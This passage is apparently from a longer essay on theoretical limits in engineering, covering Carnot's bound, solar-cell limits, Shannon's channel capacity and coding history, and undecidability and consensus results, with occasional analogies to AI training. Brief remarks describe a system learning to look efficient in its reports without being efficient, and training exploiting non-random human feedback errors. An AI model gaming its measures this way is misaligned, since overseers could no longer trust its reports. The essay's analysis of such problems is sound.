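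In the first half of the century, practice did lead theory, as some historians say. Baracca (2023), in *Technological Breakthroughs, Energy, and Efficiency at the Beginning of the First Industrial Revolution*, argues that the order then reversed, as manufacturers on the European continent turned to science to catch up with Britain. Heat engines fit this fairly well. The rapid improvement of Cornish engines ended in about 1846. Carnot's theorem showed engineers that even a perfect engine could turn only 27 percent of the heat from steam at 140 °C into work, and that more careful building could not raise this limit. *Twilight of the Steam Age, Part 1* (2024) describes how these ideas, as they spread among engineers, exposed the weaknesses of steam and increased interest in internal combustion, where the fuel burns inside the cylinder and the gas can be far hotter.

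The Cornish method also depended on having a good measure. Mine owners wanted to pump water out using as little coal as possible, and duty measured that. The method would have worked less well if an engine could have learned to appear efficient in the monthly report without being efficient.

### Diesel's engine

Rudolf Diesel started from Carnot's theorem. Rae's *Diesel* recounts that as a student he became excited by the idea of an engine that would follow Carnot's cycle. In his plan, described in Accelleron's *Chasing greater efficiency with the Diesel engine*, the piston would compress air until it reached the highest temperature of the cycle, before any fuel burned. Fuel would then enter gradually and ignite from the heat of the air, while the expansion of the gas kept the temperature from rising further. Diesel calculated an efficiency of 73 percent.

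Diesel's first test engine ran under its own power in August 1893. The pressure shot up to 80 atmospheres and the gauge exploded, narrowly missing him, according to the encyclopedia entry *Diesel, Rudolf*. A revised engine ran for one minute the following February. Diesel had hoped to burn coal dust, but he couldn't control how it entered the cylinder, and he switched to oil after an explosion wrecked an experimental engine. The engine he presented in 1897 was 27 percent efficient, which was twice the efficiency of a gas engine, according to *First Diesel engine*.

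By then Diesel had given up Carnot's cycle. An engine can keep the temperature constant while fuel burns only by using a little fuel in a lot of air. Each stroke then produces little work, and friction can use up most of it. In the engine that succeeded, the gas gets hotter while the fuel burns at roughly constant pressure. Diesel kept the strong compression, which gave the engine most of its advantage over others.

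The University of Houston's *Rudolf Diesel* relates that by 1912, when Diesel and three of his critics each published a book on the engine's history, people were already arguing about how much the theory had contributed. I would credit the theory with the aim and the idea of very high compression. It was no use as a blueprint, and Diesel's efficiency figure of 73 percent was too high by a factor of nearly three. Even so, his engine was the most efficient of its day. A researcher who picks a training method because of a theorem about ideal conditions might have a similar experience, and would also need years of testing.

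### Where the losses are, and how fast the engine runs

Carnot's bound is a single number for a whole engine, so engineers developed exergy analysis to find which parts waste work. The exergy of something is the most work it could yield in given surroundings. By Carnot's formula, 100 units of heat at temperature T have an exergy of 100 × (1 − T0/T), where T0 is the temperature of the surroundings. An engineer calculates the exergy before and after each part of the plant, and the difference is the work that part wasted.

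Suppose that a fire at 1,500 K supplies 100 units of heat to steam at 450 K, that the engine does 20 units of work, and that the other 80 units go into cooling water at 313 K. The surroundings are at 300 K. An account of the heat and an account of the exergy look very different:

| | Heat | Exergy |
|---|---|---|
| Lost between the fire and the steam | 0 | 47 |
| Lost inside the engine | 0 | 10 |
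| Carried away by the cooling water | 80 | 3 |
| Delivered as work | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 80 |

The cooling water carries away 80 units of heat, but it is barely warmer than its surroundings, so even a perfect engine could get only 3 more units of work out of it. The big loss is in the boiler, where no heat escapes but the heat drops from 1,500 K to 450 K without doing any work. An engineer who looked only at the heat would miss this loss and try to save the 80 units instead. Carnot had already written that every temperature drop that does no work is a real loss, and exergy analysis calculates how much work each one loses.

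Another difficulty is that Carnot's ideal engine delivers almost no power, because it takes in heat across a vanishingly small temperature difference and the heat therefore flows extremely slowly. In 1975 the physicists Frank Curzon and Boye Ahlborn asked how efficient an engine would be at maximum power.

A simplified version of their model gives the same answer. Heat flows into the engine at a rate proportional to Th − T, where T is the temperature at which the engine takes it in. Everything after that is perfect, so the engine turns a share 1 − Tc/T of this heat into work. Its power is then proportional to

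(Th − T) × (1 − Tc/T)

When T is close to Th, the engine is efficient but takes in very little heat. When T is close to Tc, much more heat flows in but hardly any of it becomes work. Power is greatest when T = √(Th × Tc), and the efficiency there is 1 − √(Tc/Th).

For the modern power station, the formula gives 60 percent, much closer to real performance than Carnot's 84. Plants can exceed this figure without violating thermodynamics, as Irsching did in 2011 and Keadby 2 has done since. The formula gives the efficiency at maximum power, and an engine can be more efficient when run at lower power. In the simplified model, an engine that takes in heat at 1,000 K, rather than the 749 K that maximizes power, has an efficiency of 70 percent and still delivers 91 percent of the maximum power. The result also depends on the assumptions that heat flows in proportion to the temperature difference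 and that the engine has no internal losses. Curzon and Ahlborn's paper included a Canadian nuclear station that ran at about 30 percent, while their formula gave 28.

An estimate like this can be more useful than a true bound to someone planning a power station. But it doesn't show when to stop trying for higher efficiency, because there is no converse proving that engines can't exceed it.

### Solar cells

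The best-known limit on solar cells does have a converse, but only for a narrow class of designs. William Shockley and Hans Queisser derived it in 1961 for cells with a single junction, which in practice means one light-absorbing material. Photons, the packets that light comes in, pass through the material without producing current if their energy is below a certain threshold. Photons above the threshold are absorbed, but their excess energy turns into heat. Lowering the threshold lets the cell absorb more photons but wastes more of the energy in each. The cell must also lose some energy by emitting light. With the best possible threshold, the limit on efficiency in ordinary sunlight is about 33.7 percent.

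Single-junction silicon cells are getting close to 33.7 percent efficiency, though they can't quite reach it because silicon's threshold is not the ideal one. The manufacturer LONGi has reached 28.13 percent, according to PV Tech's *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell* (2026).

To get past the limit, engineers stack two materials with different thresholds. Xinhua's *Solar cell developed by China sets world efficiency record* (2026) describes a cell with a layer of perovskite, a type of crystal, on top of an organic layer. The perovskite absorbs visible light and the organic layer absorbs near-infrared light, so each wastes less of the energy of the photons it absorbs. The cell's certified efficiency was 28.04 percent, still below the single-junction limit. LONGi reported 33.9 percent for a cell with perovskite on top of silicon in November 2023, just above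 the limit, and has since raised that figure four times.

The latest efficiency record for silicon-perovskite tandem cells is 35.5 percent, which LONGi presented on July 14, 2026 (pv Europe, *LONGi lifts silicon-perovskite tandem cell efficiency to 35.5 percent*, 2026). *Celle solari tandem perovskite silicio* (Torcolacci, 2026) still listed it as the record in October. Larger cells are somewhat less efficient. PV Tech reports 34.3 percent for a 261-square-centimetre cell.

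Stacked cells of this kind have a limit of up to 43 percent, according to pv Europe, and more layers would raise it further. Carnot's bound is 95 percent for any number of layers, with the surface of the sun at about 5,800 K and the cell at 300 K.

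## Communication and Shannon's bound

Carnot's theorem came long after the first steam engines, but Shannon's bound came before almost anyone had designed an error-correcting code. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, worked out how fast anyone could send messages reliably over a noisy line. Engineers needed another 45 years to come close to that limit.

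### Measuring information

Shannon ignored what messages mean, because the engineer's problem is to build a system that works whichever message the sender picks from a set. He measured information in bits. The answer to a question with two equally likely answers carries one bit, so identifying one of eight equally likely messages takes three bits.

If some messages are likelier than others, the average can be lower. Suppose a source produces the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A plain code spends two bits on every letter. Shannon instead wrote A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111, which takes 1.75 bits per letter on average. No code can do better, because 1.75 bits is the entropy of this source:

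H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum is over every output the source might produce, and p is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A coin that lands heads 99 percent of the time has an entropy of 0.08 bits, because its tosses are rarely surprising.

Suppose a noisy line carries 1,000 random bits per second and flips 1 percent of them. The information lost is the receiver's remaining uncertainty about what the sender sent, which here is 81 bits per second, so the line delivers 919. Subtracting only the ten flipped bits would give 990, but the receiver doesn't know which ten are wrong. Shannon pointed out that if the line flipped half the bits, the same subtraction would give 500 bits per second, though the receiver could do equally well by tossing a coin.

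Engineers now call this difference the mutual information between the input and the output. It is the entropy of the input minus the entropy that remains once the receiver has seen the output. A channel's capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of input can produce.

### The theorem

Consider a channel that flips 11 percent of bits at random. For each bit, the receiver's remaining uncertainty is

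−(0.11 log₂ 0.11 + 0.89 log₂ 0.89) = 0.50

so the capacity is half a bit for every symbol sent.

The obvious way to protect against errors is to repeat each bit. If the sender transmits each bit three times and the receiver takes a majority vote, 3.4 percent of bits are still wrong. Getting below one error in a million requires sending each bit 25 times. The transmission rate falls toward zero as the sender accepts fewer errors, and Shannon remarked that one would expect the same of any method.

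He proved that this expectation is wrong. The achievability half of his theorem is that at any rate below capacity, some code makes errors as rare as anyone likes. The converse is that no code and decoder can do this at any rate above capacity, even with unlimited computing power and delay. Sending 0.6 bits per symbol through this channel, for example, leaves the receiver with at least 0.1 bits of uncertainty per symbol.

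A counting argument like the one for sorting explains the limit. Suppose the sender transmits blocks of 1,000 symbols. The noise typically flips about 110 of them, so each block can turn into any of roughly 2^500 others. There are only 2^1000 possible blocks, which leaves room for about 2^500 messages that the receiver can tell apart, or 500 bits per 1,000 symbols.

For achievability, Shannon chose the code at random. Suppose there are 2^400 possible messages, a rate of 0.4:

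- Assign each message a block of 1,000 symbols by tossing coins, and give the receiver the full list.
- When a block arrives, the receiver looks for a block on the list that differs from it in at most 140 places. The noise flips more than 140 symbols only about once in a thousand blocks, so the right one is nearly always there.
- A wrong block might also be that close. About 2^580 of the 2^1000 possible blocks are, so each wrong block on the list has a chance of 2^−420. There are fewer than 2^400 of them, so the chance that any is close enough is below 2^−20, or about one in a million.

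The receiver fails about once in a thousand blocks, averaged over all the ways the coins could fall. At least one list must be as good as the average, so a good code exists. As blocks get longer, the proportion of flipped symbols varies less, and the failure rate tends to zero at any code rate below one half. Shannon also noted that almost all the random codes are close to ideal.

But nobody could use such a code, because the list has far more entries than the visible universe has atoms. Shannon admitted that following the proof was "generally impractical", and he knew of no explicit way to approach the limit except in a few special cases. One was a code by his colleague Richard Hamming for an artificial channel that handles symbols in blocks of seven. In each block, the channel either flips one of the seven symbols or flips none, and all eight possibilities are equally likely. The sender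 adds three check symbols to every four message symbols. The three checks have eight possible results, just enough to show which symbol is wrong, if any. This code reaches the channel's capacity of 4/7 exactly.

### A telephone line

For a channel with steady random noise and limited power, Shannon derived the formula

C = W log₂(1 + P/N)

where W is the width of the frequency band in hertz, P is the power of the signal and N is the power of the noise. A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 Hz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise has a capacity of 3,000 × log₂ 1,001, or about 30,000 bits per second. Doubling the power adds only about 3,000.

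*Channel Coding* (Costello and Forney, 2006) describes the modems built for such lines. The V.32 standard of 1986 ran at 9,600 bits per second, and a later version ran at 14,400. V.34 reached 28,800 in 1994 and later 33,600. This last speed is above the 30,000 limit for the line in this example, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, because many lines were better than that one. V.34 modems tested each line before choosing a speed and could use a bandwidth of more than 3,400 Hz. At the same signal-to-noise ratio, that bandwidth raises the capacity to about 34,000 bits per second, and a quieter line has a higher capacity.

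The V.90 modems of 1998 were sold as 56k and used no error-correcting code. By then, telephone companies carried calls between exchanges in digital form. An exchange measured the incoming signal 8,000 times per second and rounded each measurement to one of 256 levels, and this rounding was a major source of the noise in the formula. An internet provider with a digital connection could send numbers straight into the network, so downloads avoided the rounding. They used a different channel, and the limit on the old one still held. At 8,000 numbers per second and seven usable bits per number, downloads could reach 56,000 bits per second. Uploads from the customer's analogue line were still rounded and stayed at the old speeds.

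### The road to capacity

Engineers usually state the gap in decibels (dB), which compare the power a system uses with the minimum needed for the same rate. A gap of 10 dB means ten times the necessary power, 3 dB means twice, and 0.1 dB means about 2 percent more. An uncoded system that gets one bit in 100,000 wrong is 7.8 dB from the limit, so it uses six times the necessary power. With unlimited bandwidth, the limit is lower, and a code could save up to 11.2 dB.

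Costello and Forney report some codes by the power they save and others by their distance from the limit:

| Code | Date | Power saved over no coding | Distance from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamming code, 31 symbols | 1950 | 0.9 dB | |
| Golay code, 23 symbols | 1949 | 2.3 dB | |
| Pioneer 9 spacecraft | 1968 | 3.3 dB | |
| Mariner spacecraft | 1969 | 2.2 dB | |
| NASA standard | 1970s | 7.3 dB | 2.5 dB |
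| Galileo spacecraft | about 1992 | 10.2 dB | |
| Turbo code | 1993 | | 0.7 dB |
| Improved Gallager code | 2001 | | 0.040 dB |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the error rates differ. The Pioneer and Mariner figures allow five errors in 1,000 bits, while the Galileo figure allows two in ten million.

For the first two decades, most researchers used algebra to design codes. They tried to make every two codewords differ in as many places as possible, so that the receiver could correct a guaranteed number of errors. Hamming's code always corrects one error, and Marcel Golay's corrects three. The Reed–Solomon codes of 1960 were later very successful in compact discs and computer disks. But these guarantees cover the worst pattern of errors, while capacity depends on typical patterns. Algebraic decoders also began by rounding each received signal to 0 or 1, which discarded information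 about how clear the signal had been. As a result, they needed 2 to 3 dB more signal power to reach the same error rate.

Peter Elias of MIT stayed closer to Shannon's random codes. In 1955 he invented convolutional codes, which compute check bits continuously from the most recent message bits. In 1967 Andrew Viterbi published an efficient way to decode them that could use the strength of each signal. Engineers soon found that a fairly small convolutional code could save about 6 dB. NASA's standard code, which flew on Voyager in 1977, wrapped a convolutional code inside a Reed–Solomon code. The convolutional decoder's mistakes tended to come in bursts, which Reed–Solomon codes are good at correcting.

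Space missions were ideal for applying the theory. Almost all the noise came from the receiver and fit the assumptions of Shannon's formula. A fraction of a decibel was worth a lot of money, and the receiving station on Earth could do as much computing as needed. When the Galileo spacecraft's main antenna failed to open, engineers rescued the mission by reprogramming the spacecraft's computers with a much stronger error-correcting code.

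In April 1971, researchers met in St. Petersburg, Florida, for what became known as the "coding is dead" workshop. The coding theorist Ned Weldon told colleagues that they had become a small, inbred group, cut off from reality, and showed a slide of rats crowded into a pen. Irwin Jacobs, who later co-founded the chip company Qualcomm, held up an integrated circuit and said, "This is the future of coding." Costello and Forney think both men were right. Algebraic coding had reached diminishing returns, but other kinds of code had not, and chips became about a million times faster over the next 35 years.

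Shannon's theorem gave researchers a reason to keep trying to close the remaining gap of several decibels to his bound. Unlike the gap for sorting twelve objects, this one could be closed, because the theorem proved that suitable codes existed. Researchers didn't yet know whether decoding them would take a practical amount of computation.

### The cost of decoding

Shannon's theorem doesn't account for the computation that decoding requires. The receiver in the proof compares the incoming block with every codeword on the list. *Closing in on the Perfect Code* (Guizzo, 2004) explains that decoding a code that approaches capacity might require searching through about 2^1000 codewords, and that by the late 1970s some researchers had concluded that the problem was hopeless.

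Encoding was easier than decoding. Elias had proved in 1955 that codes built entirely from even-or-odd checks are, on average, as good as random ones, and a sender can compute such checks quickly. But the receiver still had to find the most likely message. In 1966 Forney proved that two-layer codes, like NASA's later standard, could operate at any rate below capacity with decoding work that grows only as a power of the block length. This removed the exponential search in theory, but in practice the work still rose steeply as the rate approached capacity.

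The "computational cutoff rate" added to the pessimism. Muriel Médard of MIT told MIT News that proposed codes tended to run up against this rate, which in practical systems might be only half of capacity. Theorists had proved that it limits sequential decoding, a method that explores one promising path at a time and backs up when it goes wrong, but a different kind of decoder could exceed it.

Resolution's planned guarantees for AI training could leave a similar problem if developers can't afford the data and training time they require.

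### Turbo codes and Gallager's codes

In 1993 Claude Berrou and Alain Glavieux, two French electronics professors little known to coding theorists, presented a new kind of code, the turbo code, with Punya Thitimajshima at a conference in Geneva. According to Guizzo, it came within 0.5 dB of Shannon's limit, when the gap had been about 3.5 dB. Costello and Forney report a smaller improvement. They put the turbo code 0.7 dB from the general limit, or 0.5 dB from the limit for codes with only two signal levels, and find that NASA's standard code did about 1.6 dB worse with similar decoding effort.

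Many experts didn't bother to read the paper. Costello and Forney recall colleagues saying "they must have made a 3 dB error", and Médard says "People almost laughed them out of the room". Other laboratories confirmed the results within a year.

A turbo code sends the message along with two sets of check bits. One encoder computes its checks from the message in its original order, and the other computes them from a shuffled copy. The receiver has a decoder for each set of checks, and neither decoder has to search the whole code. Each one estimates how likely every bit is to be 1, passes its estimates to the other, and tries again with the new information, usually for four to ten rounds. Berrou compares this to a crossword, in which solving the rows helps with the columns.

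Each decoder must pass on only what it has newly worked out, not what it received from the other decoder. Otherwise, as Forney says of such methods generally, the decoders behave like a rumour mill, where people hear their own story back and take it for confirmation.

Turbo codes did badly by the standard of algebraic coding because some pairs of codewords are quite similar, so rare patterns of noise cause decoding errors. Once the error rate falls below about one in 100,000 bits, extra power reduces it much less. But the scrambler makes the code resemble a random one, which is what matters for typical noise.

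Researchers then discovered that Robert Gallager had described equally good codes more than 30 years earlier, in his 1960 MIT thesis. In these low-density parity-check codes, each check covers only a few bits, so a decoder can pass estimates back and forth between bits and checks. This decoding needed too much computation for the machines of the 1960s. Costello and Forney find it harder to explain why people kept ignoring the codes until the mid-1990s. Gallager had suspected that the codes might be very good and had tried for a long time to find out, without reaching a clear answer.

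Later researchers improved Gallager's codes by putting some bits in many more checks than others. In a simulation with blocks of ten million symbols, one such code came within 0.040 dB of the limit, so it needed less than 1 percent more power than the minimum. In theory, another could come within 0.0045 dB of the limit with blocks of unlimited length.

In 2009 Erdal Arıkan published polar codes, with a proof that they reach capacity on a wide class of channels. The idea is easiest to see on a channel that erases half of the symbols. To send two bits, u and v, the sender transmits one symbol that shows whether they differ and another that is simply v. The receiver needs both symbols to work out u, so u fails with probability 3/4. Once the receiver knows u, either symbol reveals v, so v fails with probability only 1/4. Applying the same step again gives four bits with failure probabilities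 of 15/16, 9/16, 7/16 and 1/16. After many steps, nearly half of the bits are almost certain to arrive, and nearly all the rest are almost certain to fail. The sender puts the message in the reliable bits and fixed values in the others.

For a block of n symbols, Arıkan's decoder for polar codes needs only about n log n steps. At practical block lengths, the decoder did worse than the best turbo and Gallager codes until others improved it. The 5G mobile standard uses polar codes for short control messages and Gallager codes for data.

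### What engineers got from the theorem

Shannon's limit let engineers compare a spacecraft code with a modem by how far each was from the limit, and see how much improvement was left. It also helped settle the argument over turbo codes quickly. Engineers could have rejected a claim to beat the limit without running a simulation, but Berrou and Glavieux's claim was astonishing yet allowed by the theorem, so it was worth simulating.

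The theorem also showed that a sender could make errors rarer by using longer blocks, while keeping both the power and the rate fixed. Before 1948, Guizzo writes, engineers thought that fewer errors required more power or more repetition. Longer blocks add delay and computation, but both became easier to manage as chips improved.

Engineers could also now justify designing compression and error protection separately. A source with entropy H can send its messages reliably over any channel with capacity greater than H. A designer can therefore compress the messages to about H bits, then add protection against errors, and with long enough blocks this loses nothing. One team can write a video compressor without knowing whether the video will travel by satellite or cable, while another designs an error-correcting code for the satellite without knowing what it will carry. Shannon still saw a use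 for leaving messages uncompressed. He estimated that ordinary English is about half redundant, and this redundancy lets people read a telegram with many wrong letters.

Shannon's theorem didn't give engineers a decoder. Berrou and Glavieux found theirs largely by trial and error, after wondering why digital receivers made no use of feedback, which is routine in amplifiers. Berrou says their work proves that people can reach a theoretical limit without knowing about it. This gives theory a little too little credit, since their decoder relied on an algorithm that coding theorists had published in 1974, and they drew on the work of Gérard Battail, who had long argued for codes that resemble random ones. Leike could fairly cite the trial and error behind their last step, and Irving could cite the theory that had guided them to it.

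The noise in Shannon's theorem is also random. A channel that flips a quarter of its symbols at random has a capacity of 0.19 bits per symbol. If an opponent could read each block and choose which quarter to flip, no code could communicate reliably at any fixed positive rate, however long the blocks. (Shannon's separate theorem on secrecy covers opponents who only listen.) The difference between random and chosen errors matters to researchers who treat human feedback as a noisy channel, because the human errors that training exploits aren't random.

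### Short messages

Capacity is a limit for very long blocks, but many messages are short or urgent. Guizzo reports that Japan's third-generation phones used turbo codes for pictures and mail but older convolutional codes for speech, because turbo decoding took too long.

Polyanskiy, Poor and Verdú (2010), in *Channel Coding Rate in the Finite Blocklength Regime*, worked out how much a sender loses by using short blocks. For a block of n symbols that may fail with probability ε, the best possible rate is approximately

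C − √(V/n) × Q⁻¹(ε)

C is the channel's capacity, and V, its dispersion, measures how much the noise varies. Q⁻¹(ε) is the number of standard deviations of worse-than-average noise that the code must withstand, which is 3.09 for one failure in a thousand. *Quantized Polar Code Decoders* (2019) explains that short blocks do worse because they may happen to contain unusually many symbols that give the receiver little information, while in a long block such differences even out.

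The channel that flips 11 percent of bits has a dispersion of 0.89. With one failure allowed per thousand blocks, the formula gives these rates:

| Symbols in a block | Best rate (bits per symbol) |
|---|---|
| 200 | about 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.47 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.497 |

The random code described earlier, which carries 400 bits in 1,000 symbols, was therefore close to the best possible. An engineer who compared it only with the capacity of 0.5 bits per symbol would have thought its rate was 20 percent below what could be achieved.

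Shannon had noticed a version of this formula for one type of channel in 1959, according to *Coding in the Finite-Blocklength Regime* (2015), and Volker Strassen proved a more general one soon afterwards. Polyanskiy and colleagues added a converse and an achievability bound that are close together even for blocks of about 100 symbols. For the 11 percent channel, with one failure allowed per thousand blocks, the bounds differ by only three or four bits of message over the plotted lengths.

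Using these bounds, Polyanskiy and colleagues found that one family of Gallager-type codes stayed at roughly the same fraction of what was possible at each block length, although it had seemed to get closer to ideal as the blocks got longer. For the best codes of the time, about half of the gap to capacity came from the finite block length, so no better code of the same length could have removed that half.

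The formula can also show how reliable a code should be when the sender can repeat any block that fails. Adding protection against errors makes repeats less frequent but uses more symbols in each block. For a message of 1,000 bits on a channel that flips 11 percent of symbols, Polyanskiy and colleagues calculate that the average delay is shortest when about one block in 60 fails. Engineers have since closed much of the remaining gap for short messages. *Channel Coding Toward 6G* (2024), a survey of codes for next-generation mobile networks, finds that some well-known codes perform very close to the limit for short blocks.

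## Computation and its impossibility results

Carnot and Shannon each set a numerical limit on what engineers could achieve. Many of the best-known limits in computer science instead concern tasks that no program can do in every case, however long it runs. Software engineers still do slightly modified versions of most of these tasks.

### The halting problem

A program stuck in an endless loop can look exactly like one that is merely slow. A tester that could always tell them apart could settle some famous mathematical problems. For example, someone could write a short program that tries the whole numbers one by one and stops only if it finds a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The tester would settle the conjecture by finding out whether this program stops. According to Basu and Sabin, the conjecture remained open until November 2026, when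 an Anthropic mathematician released a proof produced with the help of the company's model Claude.

The British mathematician Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such tester can exist. In the form that textbooks now use, the proof supposes that someone has written one. It takes the text of any program, together with an input, and always gives the right answer. A programmer could then use it to write another program, Contrary, which works like this:

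- Contrary takes the text of a program as its input.
- It uses the tester to find out whether that program stops when given its own text.
- If the answer is "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs forever", Contrary stops.

When Contrary runs on its own text, it runs forever if the tester's answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs forever". The tester is wrong either way, so the halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no single program answers it correctly for every input.

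The halting theorem rules out a tester that can decide for every program whether it stops, but it allows testers that work on many programs. The proof shows only that for each tester, someone can write a program on which it fails. If a program stops, running it for long enough will confirm this, so the difficulty lies in confirming that a program runs forever. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A machine with finite memory must either stop or return to an earlier state, so a tester could in principle wait for the repetition. In practice the wait could be too long, because a device with one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states.

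### Rice's theorem

No tester can determine, for every program, whether that program ever reveals a customer's password. If one could, a programmer could use it to find out whether any program p stops on an input x. The programmer would write a wrapper that runs p on x, discards anything p prints, and then prints the password. The wrapper reveals the password exactly when p stops, so the tester would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

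In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no program can test every program for a given property of what it computes, meaning which output it gives for each input, if some programs have the property and others lack it. The proof assumes that a program which runs forever and outputs nothing lacks the property. (If such a program has the property, the proof uses the opposite property instead.) Let G be a program that has the property. For any program p and input x, we can build a wrapper that runs p on x and then does whatever G would do. If p stops, the wrapper computes the same thing as G and has the property, but if p never stops, the wrapper outputs nothing and lacks it. Testing the wrapper for the property would therefore show whether p stops on x, which would solve the halting problem.

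The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines. People usually care more about properties of its behaviour, and Großmann's claim that no program can check every AI system of the most general kinds applies the same idea.

### Programs that check programs

Rice's theorem applies to testers that can take any program as input, always answer and are never wrong. Engineers can avoid its limit by giving up any one of these three requirements.

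Many program analysers sometimes return "don't know". In 1977 the computer scientists Patrick and Radhia Cousot published a general method for building such analysers, abstract interpretation, in which the analyser works with descriptions of values instead of the values themselves. Suppose an analyser tracks only signs and has to show that a program never divides by zero. If the program divides by x² + 1, the analyser can work out that the divisor is positive, because x² is zero or positive. If the program divides by x² − x + 1, the analyser has to subtract x, whose sign is unknown, so it can't determine the sign of the result and raises an alarm. The alarm is false, because x² − x + 1 is never less than 3/4. A more detailed description of the values would remove this alarm, but by Rice's theorem any analyser that always finishes and never misses an error must raise some false alarms.

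The Cousots and their colleagues built an analyser called Astrée that made false alarms very rare for flight-control software. An early version raised about 1,200 false alarms on a single program, so they added descriptions suited to such code, for example to the digital filters that smooth sensor readings. In November 2003 Astrée examined the 132,000 lines of the Airbus A340's primary flight-control program and proved that it could never divide by zero, read outside an array or make various similar errors. The analysis took less than an hour and a half on an ordinary PC, partly because flight software avoids some features that make programs hard to analyse. Many commercial bug finders instead miss some errors in order to raise fewer false alarms, because programmers soon ignore a tool that keeps raising them.

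Engineers can also restrict which programs people may write. Linux lets users load small programs into the core of the operating system, where an endless loop could freeze the whole machine. A checker rejects any program it can't show to be safe. Until 2019 it rejected every loop, and it now accepts a loop only if it can establish a limit on the number of repetitions. Lean, the language AI companies use to certify their mathematical proofs, normally accepts a function only if it can verify that the function always finishes, for instance because each step works on a smaller number.

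A language restricted to programs that always finish cannot express its own interpreter, a program that can run any program in the language. Suppose that every program takes a number and returns one, and that someone writes such an interpreter. They could then write a program that takes a number n, runs program number n on the input n and adds 1. This program also has a number, and when it runs on that number, its result has to be one more than itself, which is impossible. Few people writing a flight controller would need such an interpreter.

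Byron Cook, Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko worked on the halting problem. Cook was at Microsoft, and Windows device drivers, the programs that control hardware such as printers and keyboards, could hang a computer by never returning. In 1949 Turing had described the basic method for proving that a loop ends, which is to find a quantity that falls on every pass but can't fall forever. Often no simple quantity works. For example, suppose a loop has two counters, x and y, and ends when either reaches zero. Each pass either subtracts 1 from y, or subtracts 1 from x and resets y to any value. Neither counter falls on every pass, but for any two moments in the run, either x is lower at the later one, or x is the same and y is lower.

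Podelski and Rybalchenko had proved that a loop must end if a finite list of falling quantities covers every pair of moments. Their prover, Terminator, builds the list by searching for a stretch of the run that nothing on the list covers, finding a quantity that falls across that stretch, adding it to the list and searching again. In 2006 Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko reported that it could handle pieces of real driver code more than 20,000 lines long.

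Terminator must sometimes fail, because Turing's theorem shows that no method can always determine whether a program stops. Its designers later complained that many people had taken the theorem to mean that nobody can ever prove that a program stops. Although the theorem is true, misreading it put people off a method that worked, much as Palmer's false limit on steam engines had done to engineers.

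### Agreement between computers

Banks and cloud services keep copies of the same records on several computers, which have to agree on what to record. In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement if messages can take any length of time and even one computer may crash.

In a simple version of the consensus problem, every machine starts with a 0 or a 1. Every machine that keeps working must eventually choose a value, no two may choose differently, and if all of them start with the same value, they must choose it. This is difficult because a machine can't tell whether another has crashed or is only slow. If it waits for a reply, it may wait forever, but if it goes ahead without one, it may choose a different value from the machine that didn't reply.

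To turn this into a proof, call a situation open if both outcomes are still possible, depending on when messages arrive:

- Some starting position is open. Go from "all 0" to "all 1" by changing one machine's value at a time. If no position were open, the outcome would flip somewhere between two neighbouring positions, which differ in only one machine. If that machine crashes at once, the others have the same information in both positions and must make the same decision, which is a contradiction.
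- Delays can keep an open situation open. Take the message that has waited longest, and suppose that delivering it always settled the outcome, whatever arrived before it. Then at some point delivering it immediately would lead to one outcome, and delivering some other message first would lead to the opposite one. If the two messages are for different machines, their order makes no difference, so the outcomes can't differ. If they are for the same machine, let that machine fall silent. The others must decide without it, and if it was only slow, their decision is wrong for one of the two orders.
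- The network can therefore deliver the oldest message, leave the outcome open, and repeat this forever. Every message arrives and no machine crashes, yet none of them ever decides.

Computer scientists soon found several ways round the theorem, each by relaxing a particular assumption.

Lynch, Cynthia Dwork and Larry Stockmeyer relaxed the assumption about delays. In their 1988 model of partial synchrony, a network may be unreliable for a while but eventually starts delivering every message within some time limit. Their protocols never produce disagreement, even during the unreliable period, and they reach a decision once the network becomes reliable, provided that more than half of the machines are working. Paxos, a protocol by Leslie Lamport that Google and others later built into their systems, gives similar guarantees. Lamport recalls that he discovered Paxos while trying to prove that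 what a group of colleagues were attempting was impossible.

Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg kept the unlimited delays but gave each machine a failure detector, which lists the machines it suspects of having crashed. In practice, this can be a timer that runs out when a machine has sent nothing for too long. The detector may be wrong repeatedly. If a majority of machines are working, they can still reach agreement provided that every crashed machine is eventually suspected permanently and at least one working machine is eventually never suspected again. With Vassos Hadzilacos, they also proved a converse, that any detector good enough for agreement provides at least this much information.

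The theorem covers only deterministic protocols, and Michael Ben-Or avoided it by using randomness. In his 1983 protocol, published within months of the conference version of the theorem, the machines vote in rounds, and a machine that gets no decisive result from a vote tosses a coin to choose its next one. Delays can't affect how the coins land, so eventually enough of them match, and the probability of never deciding is zero. This may take many rounds, since ten coins all match only once in 512 tries on average. Later protocols shorten the wait by letting the machines share a coin.

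This is one of the clearest cases in the history of engineering of theory leading practice, although Lamport's story fits it less neatly. Most of these researchers knew the theorem and chose an assumption to relax. They also stopped trying to guarantee every property under all conditions. A typical modern protocol guarantees unconditionally that the machines never disagree, but guarantees progress only when the network delivers messages on time.

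### NP-completeness

No algorithm can solve an undecidable problem, even with unlimited time. More often, an algorithm exists but takes too long. If a planner has 60 yes-or-no choices, a computer that checks a billion combinations per second would take about 37 years to try them all. With 100 choices, it would take about 40 trillion years.

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains those for which a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. (A checker who may also question the solver can verify far more.)

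In 1971 Stephen Cook showed that a problem called satisfiability is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Leonid Levin independently found the same phenomenon in the Soviet Union. The satisfiability problem is to decide, given a list of yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions such as "A is yes, or B is no, or C is yes", whether any combination of values meets every condition.

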